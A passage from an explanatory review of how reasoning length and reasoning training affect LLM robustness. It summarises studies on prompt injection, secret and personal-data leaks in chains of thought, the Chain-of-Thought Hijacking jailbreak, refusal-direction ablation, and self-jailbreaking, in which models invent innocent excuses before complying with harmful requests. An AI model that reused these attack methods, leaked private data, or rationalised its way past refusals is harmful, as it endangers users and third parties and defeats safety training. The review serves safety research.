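Wu and colleagues then graded the chains of thought, regardless of the final answer. A chain failed if it contained what the attacker wanted, such as the password. The trend reversed, with robustness falling as the models reasoned for longer, which Wu and colleagues call an inverse scaling law. On planted instructions, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On secret extraction it fell by roughly 60%, and on harmful requests the models' robustness fell by 20% to 40%.

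They explain it with a simple calculation. Suppose that, whatever the model has written so far, the next token has at least a probability p of being bad. The formula for repeated attacks then applies, with tokens in place of attempts. For a chain of L tokens,

chance of at least one bad token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

The result is a minimum because p is the lowest risk at any step. Even a tiny risk per token adds up. With p = 0.0001, or one in 10,000, the results are:

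| Length of chain (tokens) | Minimum chance of a bad token |
|--|--|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 4,000 | 33% |
| 16,000 | 80% |

The calculation assumes that the risk never falls below p, which is doubtful because a model that has decided to ignore a planted question may have almost no chance of returning to it. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models repeated personal details from a prompt, in either the chain or the answer, at several limits up to 1,035 tokens. For most models, leaks jumped at 138 tokens, the lowest limit that allowed any reasoning, and then levelled off. By contrast, a constant risk that produced leaks in half of the 138-token chains would produce them in more than 99% of the 1,035-token chains. Only OpenAI's o3 leaked steadily more as the limit rose, perhaps because low limits cut its responses short.

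The levelling off makes sense if a model usually repeats a detail early or not at all. Green and colleagues found that a model asked about a user's age tends to write down the age while considering whether to reveal it. Once the model has written the age down, more thinking adds little risk.

Part of the argument needs no assumption about p, because a longer chain includes everything in the shorter chain it grew from and so can't be less likely to contain a given word. The direction of the result was therefore close to inevitable for passwords and planted questions, and the experiment mainly shows how large the effect is. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. On Green and colleagues' task, models stopped after about 350 tokens on average when nothing forced them to continue. If Wu and colleagues' models would also have stopped early, most of a 16,000-token chain is text that the program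 made them write.

### When a bad token does harm

Wu and colleagues point out that a bad token in the chain is not always harmful. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change what the model finally says or does. If the model answers the planted question in its chain, working out that books are made of paper, but leaves this out of its final answer, the attack has failed. So the steepest fall they report for R1-Qwen-14B comes from the test where the chain matters least.

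A password is different because the attacker has it as soon as it appears anywhere they can read. A reasoning chain that works through a harmful request may also contain usable instructions, even if the model then refuses. The calculation is most relevant to disclosures like these, which the model can't undo by thinking further.

Newer models also leak information in the chain that they keep out of the answer. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records of three people, such as hospital patients, and told them to show each person only their own record. A logged-in user then tried to get someone else's. Turning on thinking mode reduced leaks in Qwen3-8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked something in the chain or the answer. Across the models with a thinking mode, between 3% and 49% of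 replies leaked information only in the chain. The answers of Apertus 8B, a Swiss open-weight model, leaked more often with thinking (79%) than without it (69%).

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found a similar pattern in AI agents, models that use other software to carry out tasks. The agents could combine harmless pieces of information into a sensitive conclusion. With reasoning on, the share of final answers that leaked such a conclusion fell from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

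Telling a model to keep personal data out of its reasoning doesn't seem to work. Otroshi Shahreza instructed models not to repeat personal data while reasoning, but this did not significantly reduce these leaks in any model. Green and colleagues told models to write placeholders instead of real details. Most models did so in about 1% of their reasoning chains or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1, which complied most often, did so in about 5%.

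### What hiding the chain leaves open

The obvious solution is to hide the reasoning, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict how much of it users see. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes these restrictions, but its own experiments suggest that users can sometimes get hold of the reasoning anyway. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal their hidden reasoning. Both models did so at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts, which is a low rate, but a single successful attempt is enough to expose the reasoning.

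Models also reveal their reasoning by accident. In one of Green and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 correctly refused to give a user's age, then began reasoning again in the answer and wrote that the user was 41. Some systems keep earlier reasoning in the conversation, where the model can draw on it later. Otroshi Shahreza tested this with Olmo 3 7B Think, using conversations in which the first reasoning chain had leaked a record but the first answer had not. The model repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 second answers.

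A refusal can reveal private information. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3-32B with thinking on refused in 75% of cases where the person had one and 25% of cases where they did not. In most of the other cases without a diagnosis, it answered "no". The model had looked up the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse, so a refusal suggested that the person had one, even if the chain of thought was hidden.

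Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent the model from taking harmful actions while it reasons. Some reasoning models can search the web or use other software during this process, and an email sent then can't be unsent, whatever the model later concludes. Wu and colleagues tried to measure this risk by telling open-weight models that they could call software tools while reasoning, then planting instructions to make unwanted calls. Phi-4-reasoning resisted every attack with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of attacks with 8,000.

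This is weak evidence about real agents, because the models had no built-in ability to use tools while reasoning and the calls were simulated. A low limit may also have left too little room to write a call, which would make the short chains look safer than they are. Still, it shows a risk that the tests of final answers miss.

### Why some models gain nothing from thinking

Longer thinking had helped o1 much less with altered images than with arithmetic. The image attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% at the highest level of thinking OpenAI showed. In October 2025, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* proposed an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis. It predicts that extra computation protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input resemble what the model saw in training.

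The idea is that a model has to understand an input before it can apply a rule to it, so if an attack has garbled the input, the model reasons carefully about the wrong thing. In one example, an image model with no adversarial training described an altered picture of an American coot, a black water bird, as an abstract representation of a person swimming. The researchers gave only this description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the label "seashore" whether it thought briefly or at length. An image model with extensive adversarial training described the same picture as a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief thinking and the right one after longer thinking.

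To test the hypothesis, the researchers compared three related image models with no, light and extensive adversarial training. The attacker had full access to each model and adjusted an image step by step until the model misidentified an object's shape, colour or texture. As a defence, the researchers prompted the model to trust a written description over the image, and gave the correct description up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, first without the defence and then with five descriptions.

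| Adversarial training | Small changes to the image | Large changes to the image |
|--|--|--|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Extensive | No success in 100 steps | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The defence helped the most robust model far more than the others. The lightly trained model seemed to benefit when the changes were small, closer to those in its training. However, with only 12 cases, the improvement is not much larger than the margin of error. Replacing the descriptions with random text helped much less, so prompt length alone does not explain the result.

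But none of these models wrote a longer chain of thought. The extra computation went into processing a longer prompt that contained the right answer, so the experiment shows that robust models are better at using a hint, but not whether they are also better at solving problems without one.

A second experiment did use chains of thought. Five models named the object in each of 200 pictures and in versions of those pictures altered by an attack designed for other models. The two largest models had to choose from 1,000 labels and the others from 30. The table gives the percentage they got right, without and then with a chain of thought.

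| Model | Adversarial training | Original pictures | Attacked pictures |
|--|--|--|--|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |

On attacked pictures, only the two models with adversarial training showed a statistically significant improvement at the study's strict 1% threshold. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, gained 6.5 points, only six pictures fewer than FARE-LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 9.5 points, and its gain would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold. The result therefore supports the hypothesis less strongly than it seems to.

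The chain of thought did not noticeably narrow the gap between original and attacked pictures for any model. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had no gap to narrow, because training had already removed it. Reasoning made the robust models better at recognising objects in general, and the improvement carried over to attacked pictures because those models could still perceive what was in them. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a different effect from reasoning that counteracts the attack itself.

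The closest match to the o1 experiments used budget forcing on InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model that accepts images. Thousands of tokens of thinking did little to improve accuracy on attacked images until the researchers adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. Accuracy then rose with longer thinking. But some versions whose training put more weight on resisting attacks started out more accurate on attacked images and gained less from thinking. The researchers suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain. If so, thinking may help moderately robust models most, which complicates the claim that the most robust models gain most.

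*Get RICH or Die Scaling* also replies to Wu and colleagues. It argues that adversarial training lets a model gain a lot from a little extra reasoning, so the reasoning chain doesn't need to be long, and that lengthening the prompt instead avoids the problem. The first point is reasonable, but the second works only if someone can write a useful prompt in advance, and in the experiment that prompt included the correct answer.

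All of these tests used images, so the hypothesis's implications for text are less certain. It would explain why thinking helped Wu and colleagues' models with planted questions, which are ordinary sentences like those in any model's training data. But harmful requests are ordinary sentences too, and thinking made almost no difference with them. A model can understand a harmful request and still lack a clear rule for answering it, or its answer may be fixed before the thinking begins.

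## Long chains of thought that weaken refusal

Longer thinking helped o1 resist attacks when the model spent the extra time on the task it had to judge. An attacker may be able to direct that time to a different task. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, describe a jailbreak that leads a model into long, harmless reasoning before it reaches the harmful request. The jailbreak worked on almost every request they tried, and they concluded that long reasoning weakens refusals. Their experiments better fit the narrower claim that long reasoning weakens refusals when it is about something other than the harmful request.

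### Success on four commercial models

Zhao and colleagues attacked four commercial reasoning models from 2025, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. The table compares their success rates with those of the best of three earlier jailbreaks designed for reasoning models.

| Model | Best earlier jailbreak | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|--|--|--|
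| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 94% |

A second language model wrote candidate prompts and revised them based on the target's responses, so a 94% rate means this search succeeded on 94 of the 100 requests.

These tests show that the attack was very effective, but not why. They did not vary how long the models reasoned, so some other feature of the prompts might have made the attack work. The evidence about reasoning length comes from a pilot and from measurements inside open-weight models.

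### The pilot and the headlines

The pilot used s1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model complied with harmful requests 27% of the time when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its usual length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged long, step-by-step reasoning.

The effect is large, but the 80% condition changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning. Encouraging a model to treat a request as a problem to solve may itself make the model more willing to help. The pilot also contained no distracting material. The model was reasoning about the harmful request, so the result is closer to cases in which models argue themselves into complying than to the attack on the commercial models.

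Press coverage left out these distinctions. Nolan's *Fortune* article, *AI reasoning models that can 'think' are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks* (2025), gave the pilot's three figures as the study's general finding, without mentioning that they came from one model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025), an announcement from the research group of one of the study's authors, gave the correct range of 94% to 100% for the four commercial models. But according to its title, advanced reasoning makes models easier to jailbreak, although Zhao and colleagues had not compared better reasoners with worse ones.

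### The refusal direction

To explain the attack, Zhao and colleagues looked for a signal inside the model that rises when it is about to refuse. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Andy Arditi and others had found that a single direction in this space largely controls whether an ordinary chat model refuses.

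Finding the direction takes only averages and a subtraction:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful instructions − average activation on harmless ones

The refusal component measures how far a particular activation points that way. If h is the activation at the last token of the input, and v is the refusal direction scaled to a length of 1, then

R = h · v

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. With only two dimensions, v might be (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) would have a refusal component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. An activation of (8, −6) is larger overall, but its refusal component is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. This operation is called a projection, and it ignores everything in the activation that is unrelated to refusal.

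Zhao and colleagues showed that this refusal direction controls refusal in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 40 layers, rather than just accompanying it. They changed the model's activations while it ran. Removing the direction raised compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%.

### How harmless reasoning might dilute it

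Zhao and colleagues then measured the refusal component after 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about puzzles. For harmful instructions, including disguised ones, the component in the model's later layers shrank as the reasoning got longer, an effect the researchers call refusal dilution. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same pattern.

Their explanation involves attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. It has four steps:

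1. Tokens that express harmful intent push the activation towards refusal, and harmless tokens push it away.
2. As the model reasons about a puzzle, harmless tokens make up more and more of the text it attends to.
3. The harmful tokens receive less weight, so the refusal component shrinks.
4. Once the component is small enough, the model answers instead of refusing.

To test this, they divided the total attention on the harmful part of the prompt by the total attention on the puzzle part. This ratio fell as the reasoning got longer, most clearly in layers 15 to 35.

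Crowding alone would not lower the ratio. Suppose a model gives 10% of its attention to the request and 20% to the puzzle. If a longer chain halved both, to 5% and 10%, the ratio would still be one half. For the ratio to fall, attention to the request has to shrink by a larger proportion than attention to the puzzle. That makes sense if the model is working on the puzzle, and it suggests that the subject of the reasoning matters as well as its length. However, memory limits restricted the attention measurements to chains of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, far short of 47,000.

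The researchers also disabled some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight earlier tokens get. They chose heads whose attention to the request fell most as the reasoning got longer. Disabling six of these reduced the refusal component more than disabling six random heads did, so refusal seems to depend on the chosen heads.

The evidence shows that the refusal direction controls refusal and that the component along it shrinks during long puzzle reasoning, but not that the shrinkage makes the attack succeed. One test would be to restore the component mid-attack and see whether the model refuses again. Outside researchers can't do this on the four commercial models, or even measure the component.

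An explanation based on dilution must also account for the model's ability to answer the request. The model has to process the harmful instruction to carry it out, so Nolan's claim that it almost completely ignores the instruction can't be literally true. The long reasoning must weaken refusal much more than understanding. This is possible, because other researchers have found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

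### GPT-5-mini at three levels of effort

If longer reasoning always weakened refusal, the attack should work better at higher reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, using 50 HarmBench requests.

| Reasoning effort | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|--|--|--|
| Minimal | 36 of 50 | 72% |
| Low | 38 of 50 | 76% |
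| High | 34 of 50 | 68% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning sometimes reduces robustness, but the rise from minimal to low effort is a difference of only two requests. With 50 requests, chance can move each rate by about 12 points up or down. The results are consistent with a small effect in either direction, but not with one close to the pilot's rise from 27% to 80%. They also give little reason to expect that a higher setting would stop the attack.

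The setting may not have changed the length of the reasoning much. Zhao and colleagues were unsure whether it controls length directly, and the attack is designed to make the model reason at length whatever the setting.

A larger comparison on a newer model found that more reasoning effort helped slightly, though it tested prompt injections. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned to plant instructions for AI agents. Against GPT-5.6 Terra, 19.4% of its single attempts succeeded at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The attacker was not retrained for each setting, so these small differences might change if it were.

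### When the chain itself supports refusal

A chain of thought affects refusal through its content as well as its length. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content contributes, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 harmful instructions that it always refused. They steered the model by pushing its activations away from the refusal direction, and varied what happened to the chain.

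| Steered while answering | Chain of thought | Complied |
|--|--|--|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | New, written under steering | 94% |
| No | New, written under steering | 48% |

Steering overcame only 39% of refusals when the original chain was kept. That chain had led to a refusal, and it seems to have made another one more likely. When the model wrote a new chain under steering, it nearly always complied. Much of this effect came from the new chain itself, since the model complied 48% of the time when it used that chain without any steering of the answer.

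Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in a reasoning model depends on both the activations and the chain of thought. Part of the 70% might come from removing the chain rather than from steering, since the main results include no unsteered run without a chain. The comparison between the two kinds of chain avoids this problem because it changed only the chain, without steering the answer, and compliance rose from 0% to 48%.

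The original chains in this experiment tended to give ethical reasons for refusing, while the steered ones tended to leave them out, although Yang and colleagues did not check this systematically. A chain about a puzzle would contain no such reasons either. A hijacked model may therefore lose the support that its own reasoning would normally give to a refusal, in addition to the dilution effect of paying less attention to the request. The evidence comes from a single small model, and the experiment did not test it with distracting content.

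### What the model is thinking about

The o1 and hijacking experiments may have produced conflicting results because the models were thinking about different things. Thinking longer about a sum surrounded by planted instructions gave o1 more chances to recall which instructions to follow, but thinking longer about a puzzle doesn't give a model more chances to examine the harmful request.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this explanation. The researchers put harmful requests into long passages from unrelated books. When a request appeared in full, 15 models avoided carrying it out 95% of the time on average, even with 64,000 tokens of surrounding text. The presence of harmless text alone doesn't seem to disable refusal, at least when the model only has to read it. Gemini 3 Flash was among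 the exceptions, falling from 100% to 55%.

The models did much worse when the harmful aim was spread over several fragments and they had to infer it. With 64,000 tokens of text, the average rate of safe responses fell to between 40% and 45%, depending on how the fragments fitted together. In this test the reasoning was about the request, and more of it helped. GPT-OSS-120B gave a safe response 12% of the time at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high.

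The chains of thought of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, suggest why. With 16,000 tokens of text at low reasoning effort, 73% of its responses were unsafe because it put the fragments together without recognising the result as harmful. At high effort, 13% were unsafe for this reason, and its overall rate of safe responses rose from 7% to 76%.

Fu and colleagues' attack also relies on a long input and a harmful aim that the model might overlook, but more thinking made it less successful. The comparison with hijacking is indirect because the models, graders and attackers all differed. A cleaner test would give one model the same harmful request and the same number of thinking tokens, and vary only whether the model used them to think about the request or to work on a puzzle.

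However, thinking about a harmful request does not always lead a model to refuse it. The pilot on s1-32B suggests this, as do results from Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a probe to estimate, at each token of a chain of thought, how likely the model was to refuse. In several models with weak safety training, the estimate stayed high while the model thought about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models had apparently detected the harm but did not refuse. Models with better safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

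Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. This mechanism differs from dilution, in which heads that support refusal attend less and less to the request. Both mechanisms could occur, since Yin and colleagues did not study long distractions. Tracking the refusal signal token by token during a hijacking attack would show whether the signal fades gradually or collapses at the end.

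These studies suggest that longer thinking strengthens refusal when the model uses it to consider the request and has learned to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. OpenAI had trained o1 to do both, which may be why longer thinking strengthened its refusals so much.

If a distraction works by filling the chain of thought, a model might resist it by deciding whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, trained six small open-weight models to do this. The training reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak from between 44% and 69% to less than 4%. But they used ready-made attack prompts and did not test long distractions. A long puzzle in the prompt might also affect the early decision.

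### Developers' responses and models of 2026

Before publishing, Zhao and colleagues sent the details of their attack to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. All four acknowledged receipt, and several began evaluating ways to reduce the problem. None appears to have published a response to this attack, and no one seems to have published a test of it on the main models of 2026.

Broader tests show that the four companies' models no longer perform alike. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as combinations that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

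Timm and colleagues say that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, but they did not measure this. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 both failed at their highest levels, so a high level is not enough. The researchers credit the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered defences, including separate programs that screen requests, reasoning and answers. Such programs could block a harmful answer even after the model had become less likely to refuse. But the researchers did not test attacks that adapt to their target, as the hijacking attack does, so their results don't show how the two stronger models would fare against it.

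Robustness can also decline from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that a simple persuasion attack succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1.

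## DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models compared with their non-reasoning counterparts

Varying how long a model thinks shows the effect of its chain of thought, but not the effect of the training that taught it to reason, which may also change how readily it refuses. Several studies have therefore compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Some found the reasoning models more vulnerable to manipulation, and others found them less so. The outcome seems to depend less on whether a model reasons than on whether its developer trained it to reason about safety.

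### Three pairs under 35 attacks

Krishna and colleagues tested three pairs of models with 35 attacks of seven types. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.51% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.53% against their non-reasoning counterparts. This difference is small, but the differences for some attacks were much larger. The models in each pair differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

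| Type of attack | Number of attacks | Success, non-reasoning | Success, reasoning |
|--|--|--|--|
| Jailbreak that a program writes and refines | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Appended optimised string | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play as a model without rules | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Codes that could hijack a computer terminal | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
| Overriding the model's instructions | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
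| Requests for malicious software | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Web code that could run in a reader's browser | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall average depends heavily on the mix of attacks, because 17 of the 35 are versions of one role-play jailbreak. If each of the seven attack types counted equally, attacks would succeed about 45% of the time against the reasoning models and 44% against the non-reasoning ones, which reverses the overall result. Neither gap is large enough to support a general claim.

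The largest difference, in the success rate of the program-written jailbreak, also varies between pairs. This jailbreak succeeded 81.5% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% against V3. The Qwen reasoning model also did worse than its counterpart, at 81.5% compared with 40.7%, but the Llama reasoning model did better, at 25.9% compared with 48.1%. The appended string showed the same pattern across the three pairs. If reasoning itself created these weaknesses, they should appear in all three pairs, so something else about how NVIDIA made its Llama model probably protected it. The figures for the program-written jailbreak are rough, because each is a whole number of successes out of 27, probably from only nine prompts tried three times each.

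### DeepSeek-R1, its relatives and o3-mini

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) compared R1 with V3 on a wider range of tests. It also compared Llama 3.3 with a version that DeepSeek had trained on R1's written reasoning (distillation), and included OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for reference. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses or successful attacks, so lower is better.

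| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 distilled from R1 | o3-mini |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Harmful requests of many kinds | 61.2 | 48.4 | 47.1 | 54.0 | 29.9 |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 85.4 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 77.7 | 19.1 |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 17.8 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 56.8 | 4.6 |
| Jailbreaks | 84.6 | 73.9 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 56.6 |
| Prompt injections | 34.3 | 40.2 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 15.5 |

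DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on general harmful requests and jailbreaks, and worse on the other three tests. Distillation made Llama 3.3 worse on every test except jailbreak resistance. The models in each pair differ in training as well as in reasoning.

o3-mini, also a reasoning model, did better than the other four on every test, and its lead over R1 was always larger than the gap between R1 and V3. Some of that lead may come from safeguards around the model that outsiders can't inspect. o3-mini was also slightly more cautious in general, fully or partly refusing 7.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 4.0% for R1.

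Zhou and colleagues also read the chains of thought R1 produced in response to jailbreaks. Some never addressed whether the request was harmful, while others mentioned the danger, but R1 still helped.

### Thinking on and off in one model

Models whose thinking mode can be turned off allow a cleaner comparison. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open-weight models, including ten that could run with or without thinking. They report detailed results for four of the ten on SorryBench, a collection of harmful requests that includes jailbreak versions. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results.

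| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, chain or answer |
|--|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8 | 11.5 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Average | 9.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the answer contains harmful material. By that measure, thinking raises the average unsafe rate from 9.3% to 16.3%. If only the answer counts, the rate rises to just 10.8%. The first measure makes sense when an attacker can read the chain, and the second when the chain is hidden. All three Qwen models did worse with thinking by either measure, while GLM-4.5-Air did better.

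The other hybrid models split in the same way under jailbreaks. Thinking made Seed-OSS and both sizes of GPT-OSS more resistant, but made Huawei's openPangu and the Qwen3 models less resistant. Because each model was compared with itself, the thinking must have caused these changes. The comparison doesn't explain why the direction differs, but the reason is probably how each developer trained the model to think.

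Thinking helped most consistently against response prefix attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Some services allow this for legitimate reasons, such as fixing the format of an answer. On one set of harmful requests, the strongest such attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with thinking off and never with it on. In Li and colleagues' examples, a model that was thinking could reconsider the opening it was given. The difference may be exaggerated for GPT-OSS, because OpenAI designed it to run at several levels of reasoning but not without reasoning.

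Li and colleagues ranked models by each one's worst result across several attacks. The three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and a thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which they take as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But the worst result usually came from a response prefix attack, where thinking helps most. Under ordinary jailbreaks, reasoning models generally did worse than sibling models that the same developer had trained to answer directly.

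In a second comparison, thinking reduced the share of safe responses much more. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied six known jailbreaks to 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of safe responses, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | No jailbreak | Jailbreaks |
|--|--|--|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0 → 97.3 | 75.6 → 52.0 |
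| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8 → 75.0 | 84.3 → 42.1 |

Some of Pangu's drop may come from the grading. With thinking on and no jailbreak, Pangu refused 86.2% of the requests, but only 75.0% of its responses were graded safe, so at least 11% were refusals that the grader marked as unsafe. One likely reason is that the reasoning chain contained harmful material before the refusal. Wang and colleagues used the same grading model as Li and colleagues, whose results show how much this can affect scores.

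Under the same jailbreaks, adding a short instruction telling Qwen3-8B that it was a safe assistant and should refuse harmful requests raised its safe responses from 52.0% to 90.8% with thinking and from 75.6% to 98.8% without it. The gap between the two modes shrank from 23.6 points to 8. This partly fits the idea that thinking works best when there is a clear rule to apply, but the model still gave fewer safe responses with thinking than without it.

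### Excuses that nobody offered

Wang and colleagues suggest that each step of reasoning gives a model another chance to be persuaded. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found direct evidence of something similar in models that nobody was trying to persuade. They studied models trained to reason on harmless problems in mathematics, science or programming. When users asked for something plainly harmful, these models often recognised the harm, invented an innocent reason for the request, and then complied.

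When asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B generated reasoning that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other chains of thought included assumptions that the question was hypothetical, that it was for a story, or that answering might do some good. People use many of the same justifications in jailbreaks. Yong and Bach added the model's own justifications to harmful requests and got past the safety training of the model it was built from, and of models from other families.

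The study covered nine open-weight reasoning models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, including distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and a small Nemotron model from NVIDIA. On 313 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, the reasoning models gave harmful answers between 60% and 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from.

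Each answer was graded from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful, even for a mostly unhelpful answer with one significant detail. This standard was low, but it also applied to the original models, so it can't account for a difference this large. Excuses don't explain all of the difference either, since they appeared in the chains of thought behind only roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

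Yong and Bach's models still recognized harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the models called them unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. This differs from the usual explanation for why further training on harmless material can weaken refusals, an effect researchers already knew about, which is that the model partly forgets its safety training. The excuses did not come from imitation either. Yong and Bach found no phrases such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical" in the 1,000 examples from which the s1.1 models had learned to reason.

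The researchers compared models with different training and fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, so the comparison does not show how longer thinking would have changed the results. Distillation can also weaken resistance to attack. Li and colleagues found that when an attacker added encouraging text to the end of a request, attacks on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 7.9% of the time before distillation from R1 and 58.6% after. This weakening is common, but other distilled models became more resistant to the same attack.

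### What changes inside the model

To see how the excuses work, Yong and Bach measured two directions in the activations of s1.1-7B, as other researchers had done for refusal. One tracks the model's tendency to comply, and the other tracks how harmful it perceives the request to be. They found each direction by comparing the model's activations under instructions that produced opposite behaviour, such as complying and refusing.

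At the last token of a harmful request, before the model wrote anything, the compliance score was strongly negative in the original Qwen model and strongly positive in s1.1-7B. Training on science problems apparently made the model more compliant in general, even though none of those problems involved a harmful request.

The excuses then added to this. Yong and Bach took 102 chains that contained an excuse and measured both scores before and after it. They also kept the earlier text the same and had the model rewrite the excuse until it produced a sentence that was not an excuse.

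| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|--|--|--|
| The model's excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| A replacement without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Because everything before the sentence was identical, the excuse itself must have caused the difference. But this test measured the model's internal scores, not whether it went on to refuse, so it can't show how many harmful answers the excuses caused.

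An experiment by Yong and Bach suggests that the outcome was still open when the model produced an excuse for complying. When they artificially raised the perceived harmfulness after an excuse, the model refused more often, and larger increases brought more refusals. Without this intervention, it gave at least an outline of what the user had asked for in about 90% of these cases. Two findings support the opposing view, that compliance was already settled and the excuses only justified it. The compliance score was high at the start, and Ri and colleagues found that a model's activity at the first token of its chain often predicts whether it will refuse. The general shift towards compliance probably makes excuses more likely to succeed, while the excuses remove the remaining resistance.

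### Fifty examples of safety reasoning

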